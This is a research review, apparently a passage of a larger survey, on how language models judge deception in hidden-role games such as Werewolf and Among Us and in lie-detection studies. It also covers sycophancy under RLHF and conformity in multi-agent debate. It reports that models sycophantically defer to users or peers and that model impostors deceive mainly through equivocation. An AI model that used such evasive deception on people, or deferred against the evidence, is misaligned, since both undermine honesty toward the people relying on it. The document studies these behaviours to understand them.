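| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 30.1% | 53.0% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4% | 40.1% | 54.6% | 31.1% |
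| R1 Distill 70B | 44.3% | 40.1% | 61.2% | 36.1% |
| Calls everyone liberal | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bauer compares the models with random guessing, which would score 37.5%. Only Qwen 3 and R1 Distill, the two that reason at length before answering, beat it. But a player who trusted everybody would have beaten all five models, because when a liberal judges the other four players, two of them are also liberals. The models were clearly not treating everyone as honest, since they failed to recognise more than half of the players on their own side.

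That doesn't necessarily make the models suspicious, because they could also answer "Unknown", which counted as a mistake. Gemma 3 12B probably gave that answer often, since its score of 14.4% is far below random guessing. The models scored low at spotting Hitler because Hitler's best strategy is to behave like a helpful liberal, and because most of them hesitated to label anyone as Hitler.

Accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off, at around 40% for the models overall and 50% for the better ones. The larger models levelled off by the fifth or sixth round. Players don't seem to gain much from the later evidence, though there is no sign that they steadily lose track of what they know. Part of the levelling off may come from which games are still running in later rounds, because games whose roles are easy to work out are likely to end sooner and drop out of the average.

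### When looking suspicious is the goal

Models may simply vote for whoever looks most suspicious. In ordinary Werewolf, that rule works well if the wolves look guilty, and it requires no understanding of the other players' goals. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tested this possibility by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case both the village and the wolves lose. The ten players included two wolves and a doctor but no seer, and the instructions warned the villagers, doctor and wolves that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

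The game ran on a modified version of the program behind *WOLF*. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games against copies of themselves. In half of the 60 games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked in earlier games. Overall, the Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the wolves 8%.

The strangest votes came from GPT-4.1's wolves, who helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, which made the Jester win. Wolves know who their partner is, so they can infer that a third player who looks as guilty as they do is very likely to be the Jester. An ordinary villager can't infer this. The wolves had also been warned, but they still voted for the suspicious player.

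The villagers did less badly. On average, wolves and Jesters drew about the same suspicion, between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while villagers and doctors drew between 0.22 and 0.51. The players were therefore quite good at separating the honest side from everyone else, but they couldn't tell a wolf from a Jester.

If the villagers always voted out one of the three suspicious players (the two wolves and the Jester) but chose among them at random, they would win one game in three. This is because they must remove both wolves before voting out the Jester. In the comparison Mittal ran with GPT-4.1, with roles reassigned at random for each game, the villagers won 35% of games. The true benchmark is somewhat higher than one in three, because the wolves sometimes kill the Jester at night. Still, much of the villagers' difficulty comes from the Jester, a role designed to be confused with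 a wolf.

Mittal then replaced the Jester with an ordinary villager, and GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games. They would have won about 30% if a random player had been eliminated each day, again ignoring the doctor. This is strong evidence that some model players can find deceivers, at least when the deceivers are copies of the same model. Because the villagers had no seer, it also means that the wolves were giving themselves away.

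Villagers won far more often in Mittal's game than in *WOLF*, where they won only 10% of games despite having a seer. Mittal's game had a larger village and may have used a better model. Whatever the cause, we can't generalize the *WOLF* result to all language models.

GPT-4.1 could tell who looked guilty, which was enough to win every game against wolves played by the same model, but it went wrong when looking guilty no longer meant being a wolf. This suggests a problem that neither credulity nor poor discrimination quite describes. The votes against the last speaker in *Carrot Parsnip* could have a similar cause, if the models treated silence as a sign of guilt. GPT-4o's votes in *The Traitors* might too, if honest players were the ones who looked guilty, though the traitors' accusations could also explain them.

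### Vague talk in Among Us

A deceiver may not need to say anything convincing. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, played every role. The impostors won more often than the crew, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors.

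Google's Gemini sorted the deceptive remarks into falsehoods, omissions of relevant information, and equivocations, which mislead through vague language without being plainly untrue. Equivocations made up 91.2% of the remarks, falsehoods 2.2% and omissions 0.7%, and Gemini couldn't classify the rest. On a sample of 50 remarks, its labels agreed with human judgements 86% of the time.

None of the three kinds of deception predicted who would win. Equivocation made up 93.4% of deceptive remarks in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The impostors' wins therefore don't seem to have depended on which kind of deception they used, and outright lies were too rare to explain many of them.

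Equivocation was also more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger take this as a sign that impostors become more evasive under pressure. The correlation might just reflect game length, because each ejection requires a meeting, and more meetings produce more remarks of every kind.

Neither the number of discussions nor the length of the speeches helped predict a crew win, but the number of ejections did. That doesn't quite show that crews win by acting decisively on their suspicions, because the count includes ejections of innocent players, and some of the other ejections won the game outright by removing the last impostor.

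The discussions may have been unhelpful because they contained so few factual claims. Gemini classed about 98% of all remarks as directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a certain room. Only 0.5% of the crew's remarks and 1.7% of the impostors' stated something as true. These labels are less reliable than those for deception, since three runs gave the same label for only 41% of remarks. But if the pattern is roughly right, the crew seldom told one another what they had seen. That would leave impostors with few accusations to answer and the crew with few claims to believe or doubt.

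## Are language models more trusting than people when they judge honesty?

Records of hidden-role games rarely show whether a person would have believed a statement made to a model. Lie-detection experiments offer a better comparison because people and models can judge the same kind of material. Participants read or watch a statement and judge whether it is honest or deceptive, and the experimenter knows the correct answer.

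### Why people presume honesty

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains how people behave in these experiments. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people presume honesty and don't even consider that someone might be lying until something triggers doubt. The presumption is sensible because conversation would be unworkable without it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar. Levine's favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is that research assistants in psychology laboratories often pose as fellow participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

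A researcher who asks people whether someone is lying has already given them a trigger for suspicion. They still lean towards trust, and they are poor judges. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine puts their average accuracy at just under 54%, when guessing would score 50%. He attributes the small advantage over guessing to a few people who are very bad at lying. Most others look about equally honest whether they are lying or not.

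Researchers in this field usually define "truth bias" as the share of statements a judge calls honest, without subtracting the share that actually are honest.

### The first comparisons

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements of honesty from people and from three 2023 chat systems (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard). About half of the statements were lies, but people judged 59% to 64% of the statements honest and the models judged 67% to 99% honest, depending on how the question was worded.

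*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reprints detailed results showing that the models' judgments depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked neutrally, the models caught about 1% of the lies, while people caught 39%. A prompt that raised the possibility of deception barely helped, and the models still called 97% of statements honest. They became much less trusting only when they were told that half of the statements were lies, in which case they called 78% of the truths and 55% of the lies honest. People given the same information called 59% of each honest, so they weren't distinguishing truths from lies. In that condition, the models were more trusting than people but also better at telling truths from lies.

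### Eight newer models

Barkett and colleagues tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half written to deceive. Each model judged every review under three prompts like those Markowitz and Hancock used, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The table shows averages across the three prompts. "Reasoning" models are those trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

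| Model | Reasoning? | All reviews judged honest | Genuine reviews judged honest | Fake reviews judged honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 90.8% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 88.5% | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 78.7% | 85% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 66.8% | 76% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.3% | 58% | 53% |
| o3 | Yes | 54.5% | 74% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 44.8% | 59% | 31% |
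| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 42.0% | 44% | 40% |

Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased because they gave a verdict of honest in 59.3% of cases, against 71.0% for the other models. That comparison covers three pairs of models and leaves out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With those two included, the reasoning models are more trusting, at 66.6% against 63.8%. Even among the three pairs, DeepSeek's reasoning model was far more trusting than its ordinary one. Whether a model reasons before answering is therefore a poor predictor of how trusting it is.

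GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 were right about most genuine reviews and wrong about most fake ones. Any judge that calls nine reviews in ten honest will produce this pattern, whatever the cause, so it does not establish the sycophancy that Barkett and colleagues see in it. A model with a low truth bias can still be a poor judge. DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of the reviews honest, close to the true 50%, but it believed fake reviews almost as often as genuine ones. GPT-4.1 was far more credulous but slightly better at telling the two apart.

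These models may also have seen the reviews in training, because the collection has been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues consider the effect negligible but didn't test for it.

### When a trusting judge is the more accurate one

How accurate a truth-biased judge looks depends on how many lies it hears. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park expressed this as a weighted average:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

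GPT-4.1 correctly judged about 98% of the genuine reviews and 16% of the fake ones. For o3 the figures were 74% and 65%. If those rates stayed fixed while the share of lies changed, the two models would score as follows.

| Share of lies | Believing everything | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| One third | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 24% | 66% |

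When one statement in ten is a lie, the credulous model is more accurate than the discerning one, though barely more accurate than believing every statement. This illustrates Levine's argument for the truth default. The two models are equally accurate when about a third of the statements are lies.

One third is also the proportion of wolves among the six other players in seven-player Werewolf. If two villagers judged each player separately, as reliably as these models classified reviews, both would judge 71% of the players correctly. Suppose each then voted for a player it had judged dishonest, choosing at random if there were several candidates or none. The villager modelled on GPT-4.1 would vote for a wolf 50% of the time and the one modelled on o3 59%, against 33% for a random guess. The GPT-4.1 villager would do worse despite its equal accuracy because it is more trusting. Its suspicions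 would usually be right, but in about two games out of three it would suspect nobody and have to guess.

### Models that disbelieve honest people

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to trust comes from *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), a set of 12 studies in which one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged recordings of people. When the speakers described their feelings about friends, Gemini judged 71.7% of the statements honest and was right 57.7% of the time. But when people who had played a trivia game denied cheating in interviews, Gemini judged more than three quarters of them to be liars.

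*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the 12 studies, Gemini was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. It caught so many lies mostly because it judged most speakers to be lying, including about 80% of the honest ones. On another set of interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when honest and lying speakers appeared in their natural proportions. Levine writes that in his own data, he has never seen people lean towards disbelief.

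Markowitz and Levine also gave the judge different identities, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, but this didn't meaningfully change its accuracy or bias. If other models are like Gemini in this respect, telling one that it is a villager may do little by itself to make it vigilant.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), a larger study by the same two researchers, covers more models and more kinds of statement. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 written statements or transcripts from five collections. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception. The "baseline" half of the runs gave the model only this summary as guidance, while the other half added passages from that theory's literature. The full design produced 39,200 judgements.

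The models' accuracy averaged 54.6%, similar to people's, and the passages did not affect it. The models judged 58.3% of the statements honest, which Markowitz and Levine describe as a truth bias. But their printed counts imply that 416 of the 700 statements, or 59.4%, were truthful, so the models had no truth bias over the whole set.

That average combines two large, opposite errors. The same four models, working from the same theories, were too trusting of hotel reviews and too suspicious of people under questioning. In the baseline runs, they judged about 79% of the reviews honest when only half were, and about 40% of the denials in one set of cheating interviews honest when 84% were.

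The theory in the prompt also strongly affected how often models judged statements honest. Models given truth-default theory judged 88% of all statements honest, compared with 32% for models given the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details anyone could check. Accuracy varied much less, between 51% and 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives a model a rule for deciding uncertain cases but no more information about who is lying.

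This is largely right, but overall accuracy hides some differences. Under truth-default theory, the models were 57.9% accurate, less than the 59.4% they would have reached by believing everybody, and they believed lies almost as often as truths (87% against 89%). Another theory expects honest accounts to contain more detail and more complications. In the baseline runs, it raised accuracy on hotel reviews to 71%, compared with 52% under truth-default theory. On opinions about friends, neither theory raised accuracy above 52%. A good instruction can help a model tell lies from truths, but only when the text contains cues that distinguish them.

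Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and the most inclined to believe statements. Because most of the statements were true, its trust may explain a small part of its lead in accuracy. But a judge that couldn't tell truths from lies would gain only about two points of accuracy by calling another 10% of the statements honest, so Sonnet 4.6 was probably also better at telling them apart.

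### What sounds honest to a model

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, looked at the reasons models give for their judgements. They asked people to argue in German or English for a set claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, even if the claim was correct.

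Four models, including GPT-4o mini, performed at about chance on these arguments and called most of them honest. The prompt told them that the author's intention mattered more than the facts. When asked to reason step by step, the smaller models leaned towards calling authors deceptive instead. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards calling authors honest whichever prompt they received.

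The researchers then sorted the explanations that one small model, Mistral 7B, gave for its mistakes on these arguments and on several older collections. When it judged a deceptive text honest, its explanation often cited accurate facts, a sincere tone, expressions of emotion or a coherent story. It judged some texts honest because the author had stated a personal belief, which it seemed to treat as proof that the author held that belief. When it judged an honest text deceptive, the most common reason it gave was that the author had got the facts wrong. Mistral was also unreliable at checking facts. In four printed examples about camels, two authors wrote that the humps hold fat and two that they hold water, and Mistral accepted all four as accurate.

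A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, and larger models may rely on other signs. But a wolf could easily supply most of the signs on Mistral's list. A model could not have learned another player's role in training, so a villager that relied on factual plausibility could check a wolf's story against little except the record of the game. That would leave a sincere tone and a coherent story, which fluent chat models readily produce.

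### When the rules say that someone is lying

Werewolf players are told at the start that some of them are deceivers. In Levine's theory, that announcement is a trigger, so it should stop anyone who understands the rules from presuming honesty without thinking. But the truth bias may remain. When Levine and Steve McCornack warned people about possible deception in 1990, their participants became less trusting but still leaned towards belief. Levine adds that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

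A rival account gives context a larger role. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, propose that people guess from what they know of the situation when the speaker's behaviour reveals little. They taught 78 participants how often each of four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, went with honesty among fictitious players of a trivia game. Half of the participants then heard that the game was hard, which implied that most players had cheated and lied about it. The others heard that it was easy. When a behaviour was uninformative, participants who expected liars judged 41% of the players honest, and those who expected honesty judged 67% honest. Context mattered less as the behaviour became more informative.

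In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street agree that their theories predict much the same behaviour, and their predictions for Werewolf are close. Players know from the rules that there are liars among them, but also that the liars are a minority, so a person with no other information should still lean somewhat towards trust.

Models respond differently to warnings. When Barkett and colleagues replaced the neutral question with one that mentioned possible deception, the share of hotel reviews that GPT-4.1 judged honest fell only from 94.5% to 93.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share fell from 66.5% to 29.0%, and its accuracy fell by ten points. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was told that half of the reviews were fake, it judged only 21.5% honest. The same rules of Werewolf could therefore leave one model gullible and make another suspicious of everybody. Context seems to decide the direction of the bias in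 many models, so a model's bias on hotel reviews can't be assumed to hold in a game.

The contrast between reviews and interviews may matter more for games than either average. An accusation in Werewolf is volunteered, like a review, while the accused player's reply is a denial under questioning, like those in the cheating interviews. A model that showed both tendencies in the game would judge a wolf's accusation honest and the innocent target's denial dishonest. People may be less prone to the second mistake, since Levine reports that seeing somebody questioned makes people more inclined to believe them. Nobody has tested this in a game. The reviews and interviews also differ in much besides the questioning, so a test would have to show models the same sentence both as a volunteered remark and as a reply to an accusation.

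Levine argues that human judges can't fall far below chance over a broad range of speakers, because a habit that makes one honest person look guilty gives away a real liar elsewhere. Scoring that low would take an unusual group of speakers, such as awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars. When one model plays every role, all the honest players share the same habits, so errors in judging them have no reason to average out, as they mostly do in lie-detection tests with many speakers. This may help explain why GPT-4o's honest players in *The Traitors* named a traitor in only 10% of their votes.

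Games also provide evidence that most of these tests lack, such as a failed quest in Avalon or a seer's report. Levine notes that outside the laboratory, people catch most lies later, through evidence or a confession, and seldom from the way somebody speaks. Villagers, whether people or models, could therefore do better than the human average of 54%.

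## Does training to be an agreeable assistant make models credulous?

The lie-detection tests compared people with chat assistants. They can't show whether assistant training made the models trusting, because they didn't include the same models before that training. A model at that earlier stage, called a base model, has been trained to continue text but not to be agreeable. A few recent experiments compare base models with the assistants made from them, though not in hidden-role games.

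### What each explanation predicts

Assistant training might teach a model to defer, to avoid conflict, or to assume people mean well. Any of these tendencies could make a model playing a villager easy to fool, but each predicts different behavior in the game.

A model that learns to defer to its user may also defer to other speakers. In Werewolf, the other players' remarks reach the model in the same prompt as its instructions, so the model might give a wolf's claim some of the deference meant for the user. If so, the same claim should sway the model more when it is presented as the user's own opinion than when it appears in a quoted transcript.

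A conflict-averse villager would suspect the wolf but go along with the group. Its public vote should differ from its private belief, and it should vote better in a secret ballot.

If training has taught a model to assume that people mean well, it has no suspicion to hide when it plays a villager. The base model should then trust other players less than the assistant version does in the same role.

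### How RLHF can reward agreement

In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward, while keeping it close to the model it started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. Their starting point is a known formula for the ideal result of such training:

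new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A base model might agree with a false claim 20% of the time and correct it the other 80%. If agreeing answers earn one point more than correcting answers, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. With the same reward, a base model that agrees only 1% of the time reaches just 7% at β = 2. If correcting answers earn the extra point instead, the first model's agreement falls to 8% at β = 1. RLHF therefore amplifies or suppresses an existing tendency, depending on which answers earn more reward.

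Answers vary in reward, and training that optimizes strongly for reward gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring ones. A few agreeable answers with very high rewards can therefore increase agreement even when correcting answers score better on average. The bias comes from the people who compare the answers, because the reward model learns any preference they have for agreement. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

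All of this concerns agreement with the user's beliefs. In a game of Werewolf, the model's user is the program that runs the game, so there is no user belief about who the wolf is for the model to agree with. RLHF can explain why a model playing a villager is credulous only if the habit of agreeing extends to the other players.

### Does the user's word count for more?

A model can move towards somebody's opinion without being sycophantic, because an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from this use of evidence by changing who holds the opinion. The model first estimates the chance of some outcome, such as how a negotiation will end, from a description and a piece of evidence. It then answers again after reading that a named third party predicts the outcome, and once more with "I" in place of the name. The shift after the third party's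 prediction shows how much weight the model gives to anyone's opinion. Any further shift when the prediction is the user's counts as sycophancy.

The table shows average shifts in log odds, the scale Costa and Vicente used for Mini-Mafia. A shift of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

| Model | Shift when a third party gives an opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
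| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

All six models gave extra weight to the user's opinion. The two small Llama models didn't extend this deference to third parties, whose opinions had little effect on their answers. GPT-4o mini, however, gave a third party's opinion almost as much weight as the user's.

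Every speaker in Werewolf is a third party, so a villager's credulity would appear in the middle column, which this method treats as the baseline, not a fault. Deciding whether a shift of 0.32 is too large would require knowing how reliable the third party is.

*BASIL* also measures whether a user's opinion makes the model less consistent with itself. The model states how likely the outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without the outcome. If its answers are 40%, 60% and 30%, Bayes' rule gives 57%. If the model says 65% with no opinion in the prompt and 75% after the user's opinion, the opinion has moved it further from 57%. If it starts at 45%, the same 10-point rise brings it closer by accident. But the 57% leaves out the opinion, so this measure treats the opinion as worthless evidence. A version for Werewolf would have to include the chance that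 the speaker is a wolf.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66. A model trained this way might flatter its user less but be easier for a wolf to persuade.

Other experiments don't find that the user's word counts most. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, suggested wrong answers to six models, either as the user's guess or as the view of a Stanford professor. On questions that GPT-3.5 had first answered correctly, it adopted the user's suggestion 32% of the time and the professor's 77%. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 38% and 84%, while Llama 3.1 8B followed both about half the time. It is reasonable to give a professor more weight than an anonymous user, but a model that simply deferred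 to the user would have done the opposite. A wolf that claims to be the seer appeals to authority in much the same way as the professor prompt.

With few exceptions, the models also followed suggestions more often on questions they had initially answered wrong. They seem easier to sway when unsure, and a villager is unsure for most of the game.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether it matters how a claim reaches a model. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B received 400 multiple-choice questions that it could answer confidently, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Chat models receive their input in labelled parts, which mark text as coming from the user, the assistant itself or a tool such as a search engine. The arguments stayed the same, but their place in the prompt changed.

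The outcome measure, yield, is the share of questions on which the model's internal state just before answering was closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. Yield was 75.75% when the arguments appeared in the user's turn, 97.75% when they appeared in the assistant's own earlier turns, and 98% when they appeared as a tool's output. It was 44% when the user only insisted on the wrong answer.

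Where a claim appears in the context therefore strongly affects whether the model accepts it, but not in the way that deference to the user would predict. Perhaps the model treats its own earlier turns as conclusions it has already reached, and tool output as fact. If the same holds in games, a model playing a villager will be more gullible when the program passes it the other players' remarks as tool output than when it puts them in the user's turn.

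### Do models keep quiet to avoid conflict?

A villager that hid its suspicions to keep the peace should reveal them in private. Yang and colleagues asked for ratings that no other player could see, and the models still became more suspicious of the people whom trusted wolves accused, so that credulity didn't depend on an audience. The players in those games didn't avoid conflict either, since they voiced about six suspicions or accusations per game.

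A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to its private beliefs. Feng and colleagues found that models sometimes miscalculated or invented facts while reasoning toward an answer someone had suggested. A model playing a villager could likewise write private notes that justify following the group instead of giving its real reason.

Most research on conformity between models comes from debates about factual questions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models answered a question, then read one another's reasoning and answered again, for two rounds, and the majority answer counted as the group's. On commonsense questions, debate made all ten groups less accurate than a vote on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On school mathematics, it made six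 of the ten more accurate. Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

Giving up a correct answer can be reasonable. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time on questions with five options, and their mistakes are independent and evenly spread. If one answers A and the other two answer B, B has an 80% chance of being right and A has a 13% chance. The lone model should switch, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer. But such switches can't have lowered a group's accuracy, because the other two had already outvoted the lone model. The losses must come from models that switched away from a correct majority, which is much harder to defend, or from three-way splits that settled on a wrong answer.

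Wynn and colleagues then tried to discourage agreement by telling the models that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This didn't significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it increased them. The original prompt had called the other models' reasoning "additional advice", which might have encouraged deference, but the payoff version dropped that phrase. A model that still believed its first answer and was only being polite would now have had a reason to keep it. The result therefore fits a real change of mind better than politeness, although a single instruction may not be enough to override a trained habit.

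Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate between agents with letting each agent revise its answer alone. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small model. In some configurations, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the share of questions that at least one agent had answered correctly exceeded the team's accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. Debate used two to three times as much text as solo revision and was no more accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the conformity to alignment training, but they had no models without that training for comparison.

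Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used prompts to set agreeableness at eight levels, from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony first. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated commonsense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and was lowest with two peacemakers. Across all the pairings and both question sets, the widest gap between the best and worst combination was 5.9 points, which overstates the effect because it compares the extremes of dozens of combinations. The small effect means either that agreeableness does limited damage in these debates or that prompting imitates training poorly.

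They also report a correlation of 0.90 between how often a debater abandoned correct answers and its sycophancy score. But GPT-5-mini assigned those scores under instructions to look for debaters that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures partly count the same behaviour.

Pressure can also come from a user who keeps asking. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge the honesty of 200 of the hotel reviews used in Barkett and colleagues' tests. "Scaffolding" here means the follow-up steps an agent goes through, such as requests to reconsider. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of verdicts. When the user claimed the opposite of the model's verdict, 16% to 34% changed. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and all six models judged more reviews honest than before.

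Jittham treats that rise in trust as sycophancy, but agreement with the user can't explain it. GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews honest at first, so the user nearly always replied that the review was fake. Giving in would have lowered the share judged honest, but it rose to 96.5%. The published figures are also inconsistent. If 19.4% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, accuracy should have fallen by 13 points, about twice the reported amount. The study gives some evidence that models change their verdicts under pressure, but very little that the pressure makes them credulous.

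Debates may exaggerate how easily a villager would give way. Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated their experiment with four arguing models, varying how many were wrong. When the arguments appeared in the user's turn, the model gave way 80.25% of the time if all four backed the wrong answer, and 12.75% if one of them backed the right answer. A Werewolf village is seldom unanimous, because the accused player usually objects. But the dissenter in the experiment supported an answer the model already knew to be correct, and a villager has no such knowledge.

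### Are base models less trusting?

If assistant training makes models credulous, base models should be harder to persuade. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran their test on the base and assistant versions of four models. Each cell of this table lists the base model's yield first and the assistant's second.

| Model | Named models argue, user's turn | Unnamed sources argue, user's turn | Named models argue, assistant's own turns |
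|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% / 76% | 91% / 81% | 100% / 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% / 87% | 74% / 57% | 96% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% / 15% | 50% / 25% | 57% / 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% / 8% | 8% / 11% | 92% / 43% |

Each version's figures cover only the questions it could answer confidently, and the assistants could answer more questions than the base models. On the questions both could answer confidently, the base model yielded at least as much as the assistant in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral.

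The base models, which were never trained to please anyone, gave in about as often as the assistants or more often. This is the best evidence against blaming assistant training for conformity. The training seems to have made Gemma considerably more resistant, but Mistral's assistant version gave in to named models much more than its base version did. The effect may therefore depend on how each developer trains its assistant.

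The result is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which assumes that a tendency to agree exists before RLHF begins and covers only that stage of training. The assistants that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested had also been trained on example conversations, which could have made them more independent even if RLHF then made them less so.

It is less clear that how often a base model yields measures trust. The prompt contains three arguments for answer A and a line stating that all three sources agree, and it ends with "The correct answer is (". A base model predicts what comes next, which in most documents like this one would be A, and it can do that without judging whether the sources are honest. The questions were also about history, government and philosophy, and nothing in the prompt suggested that anyone had a reason to lie. The experiment therefore tests conformity much better than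 it tests whether a model assumes good motives.

### Explanations that don't involve assistant training

Pretraining might be enough to make a model credulous. Most writing is sincere, and a document that states something usually continues as if it were true. A model trained to predict such documents could learn a presumption of honesty much like the one Levine describes in people. If this explanation is right, base models should be as trusting as assistants.

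Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama's assistant version three arguments for a wrong answer, followed by a closing line. The model yielded 70% of the time when the line simply stated that the wrong answer was correct, and 40% when it attributed that answer to "another AI model". With the plain statement and no arguments, it still yielded 64% of the time. A claim apparently had more influence when it was stated as plain fact than when it was attributed to a speaker. That should help villagers a little, since every claim in a Werewolf transcript has a speaker's name attached.

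A villager may also believe a wolf because it has lost track of the evidence. To catch a lie, it often has to connect a remark with a vote or claim from several rounds earlier. If it can't, it has little more than the latest speech to go on. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023), further training on 14 games improved Llama 2's ability to identify players' roles to about the level of GPT-3.5 without such training. This may have taught the model to follow the transcripts, though it could also have taught it whom to suspect. The program that estimated everyone's role for Gao and colleagues' players nearly doubled the honest side's win rate, which also suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of the evidence.

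A villager may trust the wolf because it has lost track of the evidence or because it interprets the evidence charitably. An experimenter could distinguish the two by giving villagers a short, accurate list of who claimed what and who voted for whom. The list should help a villager that had only lost track, but a charitable one should keep making excuses for the wolf.

The prompt itself may encourage trust. Many experiments tell the model that it is a helpful assistant, and a game might also tell villagers to share information and work together. When Kumarappan and Mujoo told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said, yield fell from 76% to 11%. When the wrong answer was simply stated, the same instruction reduced yield only from 64% to 50%. A warning about lying wolves might also do little against a lie that it doesn't describe. But cooperative instructions can't fully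 explain credulity, because Yang and colleagues' test games gave players the rules and no strategic advice, and the models that later judged those games still followed trusted wolves.

### How to test the claim in a game

A search found no study of hidden-role games that compares a base model with its assistant version, so the claim that assistant training makes villagers credulous remains untested in these games. All 29 open-weight models in Yang and colleagues' main test had already received assistant or reasoning training. The six closed models in their smaller trial had too, yet they grew more suspicious of wolves that made accusations. Assistant training evidently doesn't make credulity unavoidable, but the closed models are also much more capable, and their base versions aren't public. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies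 the effect of training models on Werewolf and Avalon, which differs from training them to be agreeable.

A proper test could be run with materials that are already public. Yang and colleagues have released their annotated games, and the developer of Olmo 3, one of the model families they tested, publishes versions from successive stages of training. An experimenter could give the same transcripts to the base model, the version trained on example conversations, and the version trained on preferences.

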